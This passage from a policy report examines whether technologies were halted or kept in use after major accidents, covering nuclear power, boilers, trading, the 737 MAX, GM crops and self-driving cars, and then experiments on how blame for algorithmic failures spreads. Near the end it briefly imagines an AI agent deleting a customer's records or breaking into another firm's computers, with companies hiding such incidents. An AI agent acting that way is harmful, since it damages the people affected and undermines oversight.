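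The estimate becomes smaller and less certain when the model allows for a general downward trend. The coefficient shrinks to −0.54, and *Measuring the Impact of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2014), a conference presentation with more cautious statistical tests, gives it a p-value of 0.06, just outside the usual threshold. Choosing the best-fitting period for each country and then testing the effect on the same data also makes an effect easier to find. Some of the individual results make little sense, such as a lasting effect on China from a 1969 accident at Lucens in Switzerland, and Csereklyei calls them highly questionable. Somewhat reassuringly, the same method found no worldwide effect for Three Mile Island. The final article, which has the same title (Csereklyei, 2014), concludes that Three Mile Island had a lasting effect only in the United States, and that Chernobyl's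 worldwide effect wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years.

In a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) counted operating reactors in 34 countries. After Chernobyl, the average country's yearly gain in reactors fell by 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the statistical controls. In countries that were democracies in 1985, which then had 294 of the world's 363 reactors, it fell by 0.7 to 1.2. In the other countries, the estimates range from no change to a fall of 0.3.

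These figures probably overstate Chernobyl's effect. The study essentially compares the years before and after 1986, so it also picks up other changes that began around then, such as that year's collapse in oil prices. Reactors also take several years to build, so the number operating in 1987 depended largely on decisions made in the 1970s. In the United States, where the last order dated from 1978, growth was going to end soon anyway. An accident can change the count immediately only by delaying or canceling nearly finished plants or closing existing ones. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, an earlier summary of the research, does attribute the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies.

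The study's more original findings concern lobbying. In the United States, fossil fuel companies donated more to members of Congress after Chernobyl. After the accident, but not before, individual members voted against nuclear power more often when they received more of this money. Newspapers with more fossil fuel advertising also began to publish more anti-nuclear articles than others. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but no more likely to speak about other public safety issues.

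The earlier summary reports that the slowdown among democracies was larger in those with large fossil fuel reserves. Having a substitute therefore seems to encourage retreat from a technology, because the technology is cheaper to give up and the substitute's sellers have a reason to keep the accident in the news. For AI agents the main substitute is human labour, so unions and professional associations would presumably have the most to gain from a scandal.

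### Countries that stopped and countries that kept building

After Chernobyl, Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the country closed all four of its plants. Germany also abandoned nuclear power after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, where a tsunami knocked out the backup power for the plant's cooling system. It disconnected about 8 gigawatts of nuclear capacity almost immediately and closed its last reactors in 2023. But Germany had already decided in 2000 to phase out nuclear power and had reversed that decision shortly before Fukushima. The accident revived an existing plan, which is much easier than starting a new one.

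Japan's response to Fukushima looks more like a long pause than a retreat from nuclear power. It shut down all of its reactors after the accident and later restarted some. Its cabinet agreed in 2012 to leave nuclear power, without setting a date, but by 2022 the government had reversed that decision.

After Three Mile Island, Sweden held a referendum that led to a decision to phase out nuclear power by 2010. The government then allowed new plants to load their fuel and did not speed up the phase-out after Chernobyl, despite strong public pressure. Sweden still had working reactors after 2010, so judging the outcome by Swedish law would overstate the country's retreat from nuclear power.

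Taiwan abandoned nuclear power without a major accident of its own. Lovering's *When Power Becomes a Liability* traces this to the democracy movement, which also became an anti-nuclear movement because an authoritarian government had built the plants with little regard for local opposition. The last reactor closed in 2025.

China, India and South Korea built many reactors after Chernobyl. Csereklyei estimates that the accident stopped depressing construction in China by 1995, in India by 1999 and in South Korea by 2005, and finds no negative effect in Japan. Japan and South Korea have little fuel of their own, and Csereklyei finds that dependence on imported energy generally encourages countries to build reactors. France also started fewer plants after Chernobyl, but nuclear power already supplied 65–70% of its electricity by the mid-1980s, so it may simply have had no demand for more. A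 country's distance from Chernobyl did not predict how long the effect lasted there.

China now has one of the largest nuclear industries in the world. The Jamestown Foundation's *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race* counts 59 commercial reactors at the end of 2025 and credits the expansion to cheap finance for state-owned developers and support from provincial governments. It also says that repressing protests has helped defuse local opposition. Public fear after an accident has less influence where the government owns the builders and discourages demonstrations.

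Global nuclear capacity kept growing after Chernobyl, though more slowly (GZERO Media, 2026). Lenders slowed it further in poorer countries. The World Bank refused to finance nuclear projects, partly because of Fukushima, and lifted the ban only in June 2025, according to the Energy for Growth Hub's *The Global Nuclear Energy Landscape and the Critical Role of Development Finance* (2025). The bank had also not allowed itself to develop expertise in nuclear technology, so it was badly placed to notice whether the risks had changed.

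Existing nuclear plants survived much better than plans for new ones. Csereklyei found that no country immediately closed working plants after Three Mile Island or Chernobyl. In 2013, eleven reactors of the Chernobyl type were still running, with safety improvements. The accidents slowed the spread of nuclear power more by discouraging newcomers than by driving out existing users, as the diffusion equation suggests for a young technology.

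Stopping new construction also undermined safety. Makarin and colleagues found that operators in democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates to meet demand, and that these reactors were more likely to have accidents. A freeze on new AI models could have a similar effect if it left companies running old agents with no safer replacements.

### How the nuclear industry responded

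Nuclear accidents also led to new safeguards. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, according to The Option Space, a newsletter that has examined whether disasters lead to international agreements. The institute sets standards, inspects plants and compares their performance, which puts each operator under pressure from the others. Membership later became a condition of cover from the industry's mutual insurer. The industry had a strong reason to police itself, because another accident at any one plant could have hurt every operator.

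After Chernobyl, operators created the World Association of Nuclear Operators on the same model. Governments also agreed on two treaties within five months. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a country to warn others when radiation may cross its borders, which the Soviet Union had failed to do. The Convention on Assistance covers help in an emergency. Neither treaty restricts building or running reactors. Fukushima, which received the same severity rating as Chernobyl, led only to a non-binding international plan.

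The retreat and the new safety measures therefore overlapped. Italy was closing its plants while plant operators in other countries were setting up their association.

### Steam boilers after the Grover factory explosion

On March 20, 1905, a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and caught fire, and 58 people died. A riveted seam in the boiler had a hidden crack that inspectors of the time could easily miss.

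Boilers exploded often in those years, but factories kept using them because steam drove their machinery and heated their buildings. Electric motors were spreading, but much of the electricity came from power stations that also used boilers. A factory owner who shut down a boiler out of caution would have lost business to competitors who kept theirs.

Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules in 1907 to regulate how manufacturers built boilers and owners ran them. Other states wrote their own rules, so manufacturers faced different requirements in different places. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a common code in 1915. The rules could work because boilers had a few measurable dangers, such as too much pressure or weak seams, and an inspector could check each boiler before use. An AI agent has no equivalent of a maximum safe pressure, because its behaviour depends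 on its instructions, its tools and the situations it encounters.

### Automated trading in 2010 and 2012

Automated share trading is the closest of these cases to AI agents. Trading programs place orders without a person approving each one, and many firms use them. A firm that went back to human traders would lose to its competitors almost immediately, because a program can react to a price long before a person has read it.

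On May 6, 2010, American share prices dropped by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. During this "Flash Crash", some shares briefly traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Investigators concluded that one fund had used a program to sell a very large number of futures contracts without regard to price, and that other programs had then rapidly sold to one another. Five years later, prosecutors charged a trader in London with manipulating the same market that day, but nobody could attribute the crash to a single firm's defective product.

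An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds in the futures contract at the centre of the crash, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. In June 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, approved rules that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. It later replaced these with limits that prevent trades at prices too far from recent ones.

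Knight Capital's failure on August 1, 2012, was easier to blame on one company. A technician had not copied new software to one of its eight servers, and old code on that server sent millions of unintended orders. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Brokers switched suppliers very quickly, sending their customers' orders to Knight's competitors. Investors had to rescue the company within days, and a rival trading firm merged with it the following year.

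The SEC already required brokers to block erroneous orders before they reached the market, and in 2013 it fined Knight Capital $12 million for breaking that rule. In 2014 it also required exchanges and other central trading systems to test their software and report failures. The Knight case shows that a safety rule can fail badly in practice. It also shows why a failure may not threaten the technology, since Knight's competitors gained from its collapse and had no reason to stop automated trading.

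The comparison with AI agents has limits. Share trading passes through a few exchanges, which can pause every trading program at once without knowing how any of them works. A retailer's refund agent, a hospital's scheduling agent and a programmer's coding agent share no such gateway, unless they rent the same model. Exchanges can also cancel mistaken trades, but some harms an AI agent could cause, such as the theft of medical records, can't be reversed. The losses in 2010 and 2012 were also purely financial, and a trading program that had killed people might have drawn a very different response.

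### The 737 MAX after two crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, and killed 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, and killed 157. In both cases an automatic system had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had not mentioned the system in the pilots' manual.

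Airlines kept flying the 737 MAX after the first crash. Regulators grounded it almost everywhere within three days of the second. The American grounding lasted 20 months, until November 2020, and commercial flights in China did not resume until January 2023. Several dozen airlines had bought the aircraft, but a handful of regulators could stop them all from flying it, even if the airlines considered the risk acceptable.

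Regulators let the aircraft return to service with the automatic system still installed. The US Federal Aviation Administration required Boeing to make the system compare two sensors, act only once each time it was triggered, and leave pilots enough control to override it. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. The system could still act without the pilot's approval, but within tighter limits. In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell regulators more about systems of this kind.

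Airlines had good reasons to wait for the grounded Boeing 737 MAX. They had ordered thousands of them, the plane burned less fuel than older models, and Airbus, the only large alternative supplier, had a waiting list of several years. Meanwhile, they could fly older aircraft or cut routes. Most of the blame fell on Boeing, and passengers kept flying in other manufacturers' planes. The case is most relevant to AI when one supplier's model has an identifiable flaw. It also suggests that a chokepoint can halt a technology completely and later allow it to return, as long as engineers can find the flaw and test the repair. This would be difficult for AI, because developers often cannot say exactly why a model behaved as it did.

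### A technology that stalled after somebody else's disaster

No accident with genetically modified crops caused the backlash against them in Europe. AI Impacts lists two unrelated events as triggers: the discovery in the mid-1990s that mad cow disease had spread to people, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997. Opposition to genetically modified organisms rose by more than ten percentage points in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. Campaigners persuaded supermarkets to remove the products, and national bans led to what AI Impacts describes as an effective moratorium in the European Union that persists today.

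The supermarkets were a chokepoint between millions of shoppers and thousands of farmers. Ordinary crops were a perfect substitute for the modified ones, in which most shoppers could see no benefit. AI Impacts says it is less confident about examples without a dedicated case study, and the two events were so close together that it is difficult to say which of them mattered, or whether either did. Still, the case suggests that blame for a failed product can spill over to another technology when people already distrust the companies and regulators responsible for both.

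### How far the comparisons reach AI

AI agents look more like boilers or trading programs than like airships or reactors in how many independent adopters they have. As with automated trading, competition also pushes organizations to use them, at least in programming, finance and cybersecurity. A hospital is under less pressure to match a rival's faster scheduling agent.

The availability of substitutes is less reassuring for AI suppliers. A company that still employs clerks can give up its agent about as easily as a country with plenty of coal could do without a new reactor. But the company may lose that option if its clerks leave, while the coal remained available. A reactor is expensive to build and cheap to run, so its owner has a strong reason to keep it going after an accident somewhere else. By contrast, a company that rents an agent by the month can stop at little cost. It can also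 start again the following month, while a country that loses its nuclear engineers may need decades to restart.

After an AI failure, people might blame one supplier, as they blamed Boeing and Knight, or the whole technology, as many Europeans did after Chernobyl. The historical cases cannot show which is more likely, because each accident happened only once.

There are also too few cases to separate the effects of these features. The 737 MAX had a large payoff, scarce substitutes and a single company to blame, so any of the three could explain its return. The nuclear accidents are not independent cases. The New York Times mentioned Three Mile Island far more often after Chernobyl, and each accident probably changed how people understood the next.

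Choosing famous disasters also exaggerates the effect of disasters in general. The accident at the Lucens reactor in Switzerland, which few people outside the industry remember, had the same severity rating as Three Mile Island, yet Csereklyei found no worldwide reduction in reactor construction afterwards. A fair sample would include many more accidents like Lucens and more technologies that stayed in use after a year of serious problems. The two strongest cases for a reversal, airships and American nuclear power, also involve industries that were already losing to competitors or running out of customers. AI agents are spreading quickly, so an attempt to halt them after a similar accident would meet much more resistance from people who want to keep using them.

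| Case | Harm | Adopters | Payoff from continuing | Substitute at hand | Target of blame | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger airships, 1937 | 36 deaths | One main operator | Small and shrinking | Flying boats by 1939 | Hydrogen; nobody found the cause of the fire | Passenger service ended after the US refused to sell helium |
| US nuclear power, 1979 | No measurable deaths | Electricity utilities | Low because of excess capacity | Coal, later gas | Operators, design and regulators | No new construction for about 30 years; stricter rules and an industry inspection body |
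| Nuclear power after Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 early deaths; disputed estimate of 9,000 later | About 30 countries | Highest where fuel was scarce | Fossil fuels | Soviet design and operators; in some countries, nuclear power itself | Italy closed its plants and growth slowed elsewhere; two treaties and an international operators' body |
| Nuclear power after Fukushima, 2011 | No early radiation deaths; large evacuation | About 30 countries | Highest where fuel was scarce | Fossil fuels and renewables | The operator, regulators and nuclear power itself | Germany left by 2023, Japan shut down and partly restarted, China kept building |
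| Steam boilers, 1905 | 58 deaths | Very many factories | High | Electric motors, often dependent on steam | A hidden crack and weak standards | No general stoppage; Massachusetts rules in 1907, national code in 1915 |
| Automated trading, Flash Crash, 2010 | Prices fell 5–6% in minutes, then recovered | Many trading firms | Very high | Human traders, but far slower | Several traders and the market's design | Five-second pause in one futures contract; automatic trading halts |
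| Automated trading, Knight Capital, 2012 | Loss of more than $460 million | Many trading firms | Very high | Human traders, but far slower | Knight | No general stoppage; customers switched firms, and the SEC fined Knight and tightened software rules for exchanges |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | 346 deaths | Several dozen airlines | High | Older aircraft; long wait for Airbus | Boeing, and to some extent its regulator | Grounded for 20 months in the US; returned with new software, training and disclosure rules |

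## Self-driving cars after serious crashes

Self-driving cars have been failing in public for longer than any other autonomous AI. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, and Uber later sold its self-driving unit. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged an injured pedestrian along a street in San Francisco, and GM later closed Cruise's taxi business. Yet driverless taxis now operate in over a dozen American cities, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). The largest operator is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

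### Uber in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night when a self-driving Uber car hit her at 39 mph. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had turned off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, and its own system could not brake hard once a crash was unavoidable. Emergency braking therefore depended on the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking at her phone.

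The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing among the contributing factors. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one less than five months before the accident, while Cruise still used two, as Fortune (2019) reported. Uber's testing unit also had no separate safety division. Rivals could therefore point to specific practices at Uber that they did not share. Waymo's chief executive said within a week of the accident that he was confident his company's cars would have handled the situation.

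Uber immediately stopped its tests everywhere. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's tests in the state, where the company kept about half of its 200 self-driving cars, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Arizona governor suspends Uber's ability to test self-driving cars*. Ducey had worked hard to attract the industry, and earlier that month he had allowed cars with nobody behind the wheel. His suspension applied only to Uber, although Waymo, Intel and Cruise were testing in the same area (Korosec, 2018, *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor*). Limiting it to one company let him respond to the death without giving up the industry.

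Uber resumed testing on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December. Two years later it handed its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, and invested $400 million in the combined company. The crash was probably only part of the reason, since Uber was also losing a lot of money and the pandemic had cut demand for its rides. Aurora launched driverless truck deliveries in Texas in 2025. Uber now offers Waymo's cars through its app in some cities, so it has in effect switched suppliers.

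Toyota also paused its tests on American roads, but the wider interruption was short. Transport Topics' *Fear of Autonomous Vehicles Rises After High-Profile Roadway Deaths* reported that Waymo and GM kept their plans for driverless taxi services. Waymo opened one in the Phoenix suburbs nine months after the crash, but most of its cars still carried a safety driver, and it did not offer fully driverless rides to the general public there until October 2020. GM missed its 2019 target. It is hard to say how much of this delay came from caution after Tempe, since the companies had also underestimated the difficulty of city driving.

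In surveys by the motoring association AAA, the share of drivers who said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% that December, then rose to 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after the crash, according to Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*. The rise reversed two thirds of the previous year's fall. It was largest among millennials, from 49% to 64%, according to AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018). A Tesla driver using the company's Autopilot system had also died five days after Herzberg's death, so the survey measured the effect of more than one accident.

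A year later 71% were still afraid, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey*. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that 55% of respondents in the same 2019 survey expected most cars to be able to drive themselves within ten years. Many people evidently disliked the idea of riding in these cars but did not expect anyone to stop their spread.

### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise was in trouble with San Francisco before October 2023. Its cars had driven through firefighting scenes and over fallen power lines, and about 20 of them had once lost contact with the company's control centre and blocked traffic. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former safety adviser to the federal road safety regulator (NHTSA), describes these incidents and similar problems at Waymo. She thought the mood in the city had already turned against self-driving cars. Even so, in August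 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission let both companies charge for rides throughout the city at any hour.

On October 2, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her too and stopped. Its software misclassified the type of collision, and the taxi then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, saying that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. In November it recalled 950 cars for a software update and its chief executive resigned, and in December it cut about 900 jobs. In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the taxi business, after spending more than $10 billion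 on Cruise.

One company was forced out, but Waymo kept operating on the same streets. On March 1, 2024, five months after the accident, the Public Utilities Commission allowed it to extend its paid service to Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco, over objections from local governments. California also passed a law in 2024 that tightened the rules for the whole industry. Starting in July 2026, police can give companies formal notices when their driverless cars break traffic laws.

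AAA's polls show no increase in fear after the dragging. AAA changed its survey method, and its figures are comparable only from 2021, according to AutoVision News' *AVs Fail To Gain Consumer Trust*. The share of drivers who were afraid was 55% in 2022, 68% in 2023 and 66% in 2024, according to Fronteras Desk's *Survey* (2024). The 2024 survey took place three months after the dragging. Carey's *AAA* gives its sample as 1,010 drivers and its margin of error as 4.1 points, so it could easily have missed a small rise. By January 2025 the share had dropped to 61%, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

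The large jump, from 55% to 68%, came before the dragging. AAA's director of automotive engineering research blamed well-publicised incidents with the driver-assistance systems already in people's cars. If he was right, incidents with supervised systems affected opinion of driverless ones. AAA did not test this explanation, but it is plausible, since about four in ten drivers in the 2024 survey either thought they could buy a car that would drive while they slept or weren't sure.

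### The missing part of the video

Cruise's worst mistake may have been what it told regulators. The DMV said that Cruise's staff met with its officials the day after the accident and showed them video only up to the car's first stop. It said it learned about the dragging later, from another government agency. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to show several agencies the full video, but internet problems interrupted it, and staff did not tell the officials that the car had dragged the woman. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

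The comparison with Uber seems to support the idea that concealment mattered more than the harm. Uber's car killed someone, and Uber was testing again in Pennsylvania nine months later. The woman in San Francisco survived and a human driver had caused the first impact, yet Cruise never got its California driverless permits back. Cruise kept those permits for three weeks after the accident and lost them only after officials learned about the missing information.

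Officials learned that the car had dragged a person at almost the same time as they learned that Cruise had left this out. Either could have led to the suspension, and the DMV gave both as reasons. A car that cannot detect a person trapped underneath it is dangerous even if its owner reports the crash fully. If Cruise had given an honest account on October 3, the suspension might simply have come sooner. But it would probably have been easier to lift, because the software could be repaired in weeks and regulators would have had less reason to doubt Cruise's account of the repair.

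Cruise's fines for concealment totaled about $2.1 million, or roughly 0.02% of what GM had spent on the company. It paid $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 in a criminal case in which it admitted giving federal investigators a false report. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could not earn money or gather driverless experience in its main market while Waymo did both.

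GM said it closed Cruise because the business was expensive to build and competition was growing. That explanation has some support, since Ford and Volkswagen closed their own self-driving venture, Argo AI, in October 2022 without any comparable accident. Cruise might have failed anyway, but the accident and the concealment made a costly project harder to defend.

### Waymo's growth and Tesla's drivers

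Waymo's growth is the best evidence against a general retreat. The ride figures below are the company's own.

| Date | Rides a week | Areas with public service |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | Phoenix and San Francisco |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | The same, and part of Los Angeles |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | The same, and Austin |
| February 2026 | More than 400,000 | Six metropolitan areas, including Atlanta and Miami |

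Rides increased fivefold in the year that included the Cruise accident and fivefold again in the next eleven months, with no sign that growth slowed. This doesn't prove that the accident had no effect on demand. Waymo had a waiting list in San Francisco until June 2024, so people on it could have replaced any customers who decided against driverless taxis. Waymo also grew partly because its main competitor disappeared.

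Waymo has since had failures of its own. It recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses, and in January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Federal regulators investigated both problems but did not take the cars off the road. Waymo opened its service to selected riders in four more cities that February. Its software has not yet been clearly responsible for a death, so nobody knows whether the public would be as forgiving of the market leader as it was of the industry after Uber and Cruise failed. Suspending Waymo would also leave most riders without another driverless service.

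Tesla's history is different because customers own its cars. A driver using Autopilot died in Florida in May 2016, and NHTSA closed its investigation the following January without finding a defect. By 2023, IEEE Spectrum had counted at least 25 confirmed deaths linked to automated driving in the United States, mostly under systems that a human driver was supposed to supervise. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. It delivered the change as a software update, and customers kept Autopilot. Tesla began a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat, and started offering some rides without one in January 2026.

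Regulators were slower to restrict Tesla than Uber or Cruise, even though more people had died in crashes involving Autopilot. The law held the driver responsible for supervising the car, which gave Tesla some protection from blame. Tesla also had no fleet permit for regulators to suspend, and turning off Autopilot would have taken away a feature that many people had paid for and used every day.

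### Fear among people who have not ridden

Most Americans still say they don't want to ride in a driverless car. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 71% said they would be not too or not at all comfortable doing so, according to *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026). Among people who had taken a ride, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not. Pew's comparison exaggerates the effect of riding, because people who already like the idea are more likely to try it. A later survey by Cox Automotive, which provides services to car dealers, gives better evidence because Cox asked riders directly whether their opinion had changed. Marketplace reported that 83% said the experience had improved it, although riders may misremember what they thought before.

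Pew's survey found that 5% of people had been in one of these cars, and Cox's found 18%, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. Eighteen percent of American adults is nearly 50 million people. Waymo had given a little over 20 million rides by the end of 2025, many of them to regular customers, so the Cox figure can hardly be right, and even Pew's looks high. Some respondents may have been thinking of a Tesla with driver assistance on. Cox also found that 55% of Americans were open to using a robotaxi, a figure that deserves the same caution.

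Attitudes have not clearly improved over the long term either. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers had become less comfortable with fully automated taxis over those years and more likely to prefer driver assistance. It surveyed only licensed drivers who were at least somewhat familiar with vehicle automation. They became more comfortable with automated trains and subways over the same period, so the decline in comfort did not extend to all automated transport.

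Driverless taxis therefore spread quickly while most people said they were afraid of them. A service can fill its cars with a small, enthusiastic minority. Pew found that only 7% of adults were very comfortable with riding in one, but that is more than 15 million people. Opposition from the other 93% would matter only if it persuaded governments to act, and many of them seem to want rules more than a ban. *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the safety campaign Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, reports that 81% of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, but 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. The group lobbies for such requirements, and the wording of a question like that can strongly influence the answer.

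### A test of 17 events

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used statistics to look for the effects of such events. They took 75 self-driving incidents between July 2014 and February 2025 from the AI Incident Database, which collects cases mainly from news reports. They chose 17 events: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three deployments. For each event, they compared the average number of incidents per month, in standardised units, in the six months before and after.

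Abraham and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, because seventeen tests at the usual 5% threshold will produce about one false positive on average even if no event has any effect. After the correction, none of the changes was statistically significant. The changes also didn't consistently go in the expected direction. Of the nine events they expected to raise the number of incidents, three were followed by an increase and four by a decrease. Of the eight they expected to reduce it, three were followed by a decrease and four by an increase.

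The study measured reported incidents, which depend on how much the cars drive, how safely they drive and how interested journalists are, so its result doesn't show that crashes have no effect on the use of self-driving cars. After Cruise suspended its service, reported incidents rose slightly because the press was paying more attention, while collisions involving Cruise's cars in the DMV's records dropped to almost none. In the period covered by both sources, the monthly numbers of incidents in the database and collisions in the DMV's records had a correlation of only 0.12.

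The test was also too weak to find most effects. The database contains about 0.6 incidents a month, with a standard deviation of about 0.87. For two six-month periods with that much variation, the change needed for significance, before any correction, is roughly

2.23 × 0.87 × √(2/6) ≈ 1.1 incidents a month

The number of incidents would have to nearly triple to reach this threshold. It could not fall by that much, because the average was only 0.6 a month. Even an accident that ended self-driving cars altogether could therefore fall short of the threshold. The estimated change after Tempe was a decrease of 0.68 standard deviations, or three or four fewer incidents in six months.

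Abraham and colleagues think the null result is informative because companies may stop operating so quickly after a fatal crash that the shock and the response fall within the same six months and cancel out. This fits what Uber did, but random variation in a handful of incidents would look the same. Their data on miles driven come closer to measuring adoption. Companies' reported autonomous mileage in California peaked at 1.05 million miles in August 2023, two months before the Cruise accident. But those figures cover test driving and not Waymo's commercial service, so a fall partly reflects cars moving from testing to commercial service.

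The study's comparison with deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video made with AI, is more useful. After Tempe, Uber stopped testing at once and regulators had a known company to investigate. Deepfake makers are often anonymous and use software that thousands of others have copied from public websites. Abraham and colleagues estimate that the risk of deepfake incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of their data. They found a significant decrease after TikTok restricted deepfakes in 2020, but none after broader measures such as the European Union's AI law. They conclude that a rule works when it applies to a platform or company that can enforce it. The TikTok result rests on very few cases, since the database recorded only about 0.2 deepfake incidents a month in those early years. Even without these statistics, regulators can order a known company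 to stop more easily than they can an anonymous deepfake maker.

### From licensed fleets to software agents

Autonomous taxis lack two of the four features that are supposed to protect AI from reversal. A few companies operate nearly all of them, and a taxi with a human driver is an excellent substitute. But they kept spreading after the accidents. Apparently it was enough that blame fell mostly on one company and that investors were willing to spend billions on its rivals. Two major cases are too few to show which mattered more. Fear of all self-driving cars did rise after Tempe, but regulators didn't hold one company's crash against the others when granting permits.

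The biggest difference between self-driving cars and AI agents is that the cars need permits. Arizona and California could stop one company's cars within days and let the others continue, much as aviation regulators grounded the 737 MAX and left other aircraft flying. A retailer needs no comparable licence to let an agent pay refunds. If its agent causes serious harm, the government may have to bring a lawsuit or pass a new law. Either takes much longer, and a new law may apply to every company, so it is harder for regulators to restrict only the company at fault. A developer could cut off a hosted model as quickly as California stopped Cruise, but agents that run on open-weight models are more like the deepfake tools.

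Regulators also know much more about self-driving cars than about AI agents. California requires test operators to report how far their cars have driven and to report any collision within ten days. Cruise's dragging incident was harder to hide because it happened on a city street, on camera, and several agencies were asking about it. If a company's agent deletes a customer's records or breaks into another firm's computers, the company may be the only one that knows. Companies are therefore more likely to succeed in hiding incidents involving agents, so they have less incentive to be honest. If they are found out, regulators may have no permit to revoke.

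A driverless taxi also stays in one city, where residents can see it and complain to officials with power over it. Cruise had to leave hundreds of cars idle. An agent can work for customers in fifty countries at once, so if one government restricts the company, it can often carry on elsewhere.

The Tempe accident happened with a human operator in charge of Uber's car, so it is a reason for caution about the popular response of putting a person back in charge after an agent fails. The NTSB described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when a machine usually works, and found that Uber had done too little to guard against it. She was supervising a single car, and a clerk approving hundreds of an agent's actions an hour would probably do worse.

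## Experiments on whether people blame one system or all AI

After the Tempe accident, Americans became more afraid of self-driving cars in general, but Arizona suspended only Uber's tests. To see how far blame usually spreads, researchers give two groups accounts of a failure that differ only in who or what caused it, then ask each group what they expect from others of the same kind.

### One story, with an algorithm or a person at fault

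*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 such studies with 3,724 participants, all on failures in government services. The researchers preregistered the studies, recording their plans before collecting any data.

The first study used a real news story about Tammy Dobbs, a woman in Arkansas with cerebral palsy. The state had given her 56 hours of home care a week, and in 2016 an algorithm cut this to 32 hours without explanation. About half of the 205 participants read that an algorithm had made the cut, and the rest read that a person had. The researchers then asked the first group how likely it was that an algorithm used by another state, Kentucky, would miscalculate disability benefits. They asked the second group the same question about a person employed by Kentucky.

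On a scale from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), the average answer was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Longoni and colleagues call this greater generalisation of AI failures "algorithmic transference", a form of spillover. The effect is modest. A randomly chosen participant who read about the algorithm would give a higher rating than one who read about the person roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

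The result held in a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans (4.81 against 4.30) and among 202 people who worked or had trained in computing or high technology (5.30 against 4.78). A technical background evidently did little to weaken the effect. In a later study, participants' scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms made no difference either.

Longoni and colleagues measured discomfort with technology on a five-point scale and found a reliable effect only among people who scored above about 3.17. The average score was 3.41. Managers at companies that adopt AI agents early are presumably more comfortable with technology than most people, so they may generalise less from a failure than the public does.

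The main weakness of these studies is that every participant read about a failure before rating Kentucky. Some may already have believed that algorithms get benefits wrong more often than officials do, in which case part of the gap existed before they read the story. In several of the later studies, the researchers told everyone that 35–40% of benefit calculations were inaccurate, so both groups started with the same error rate for the service as a whole. Participants could still guess that algorithms made more than their share of the mistakes.

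### Why people see algorithms as alike

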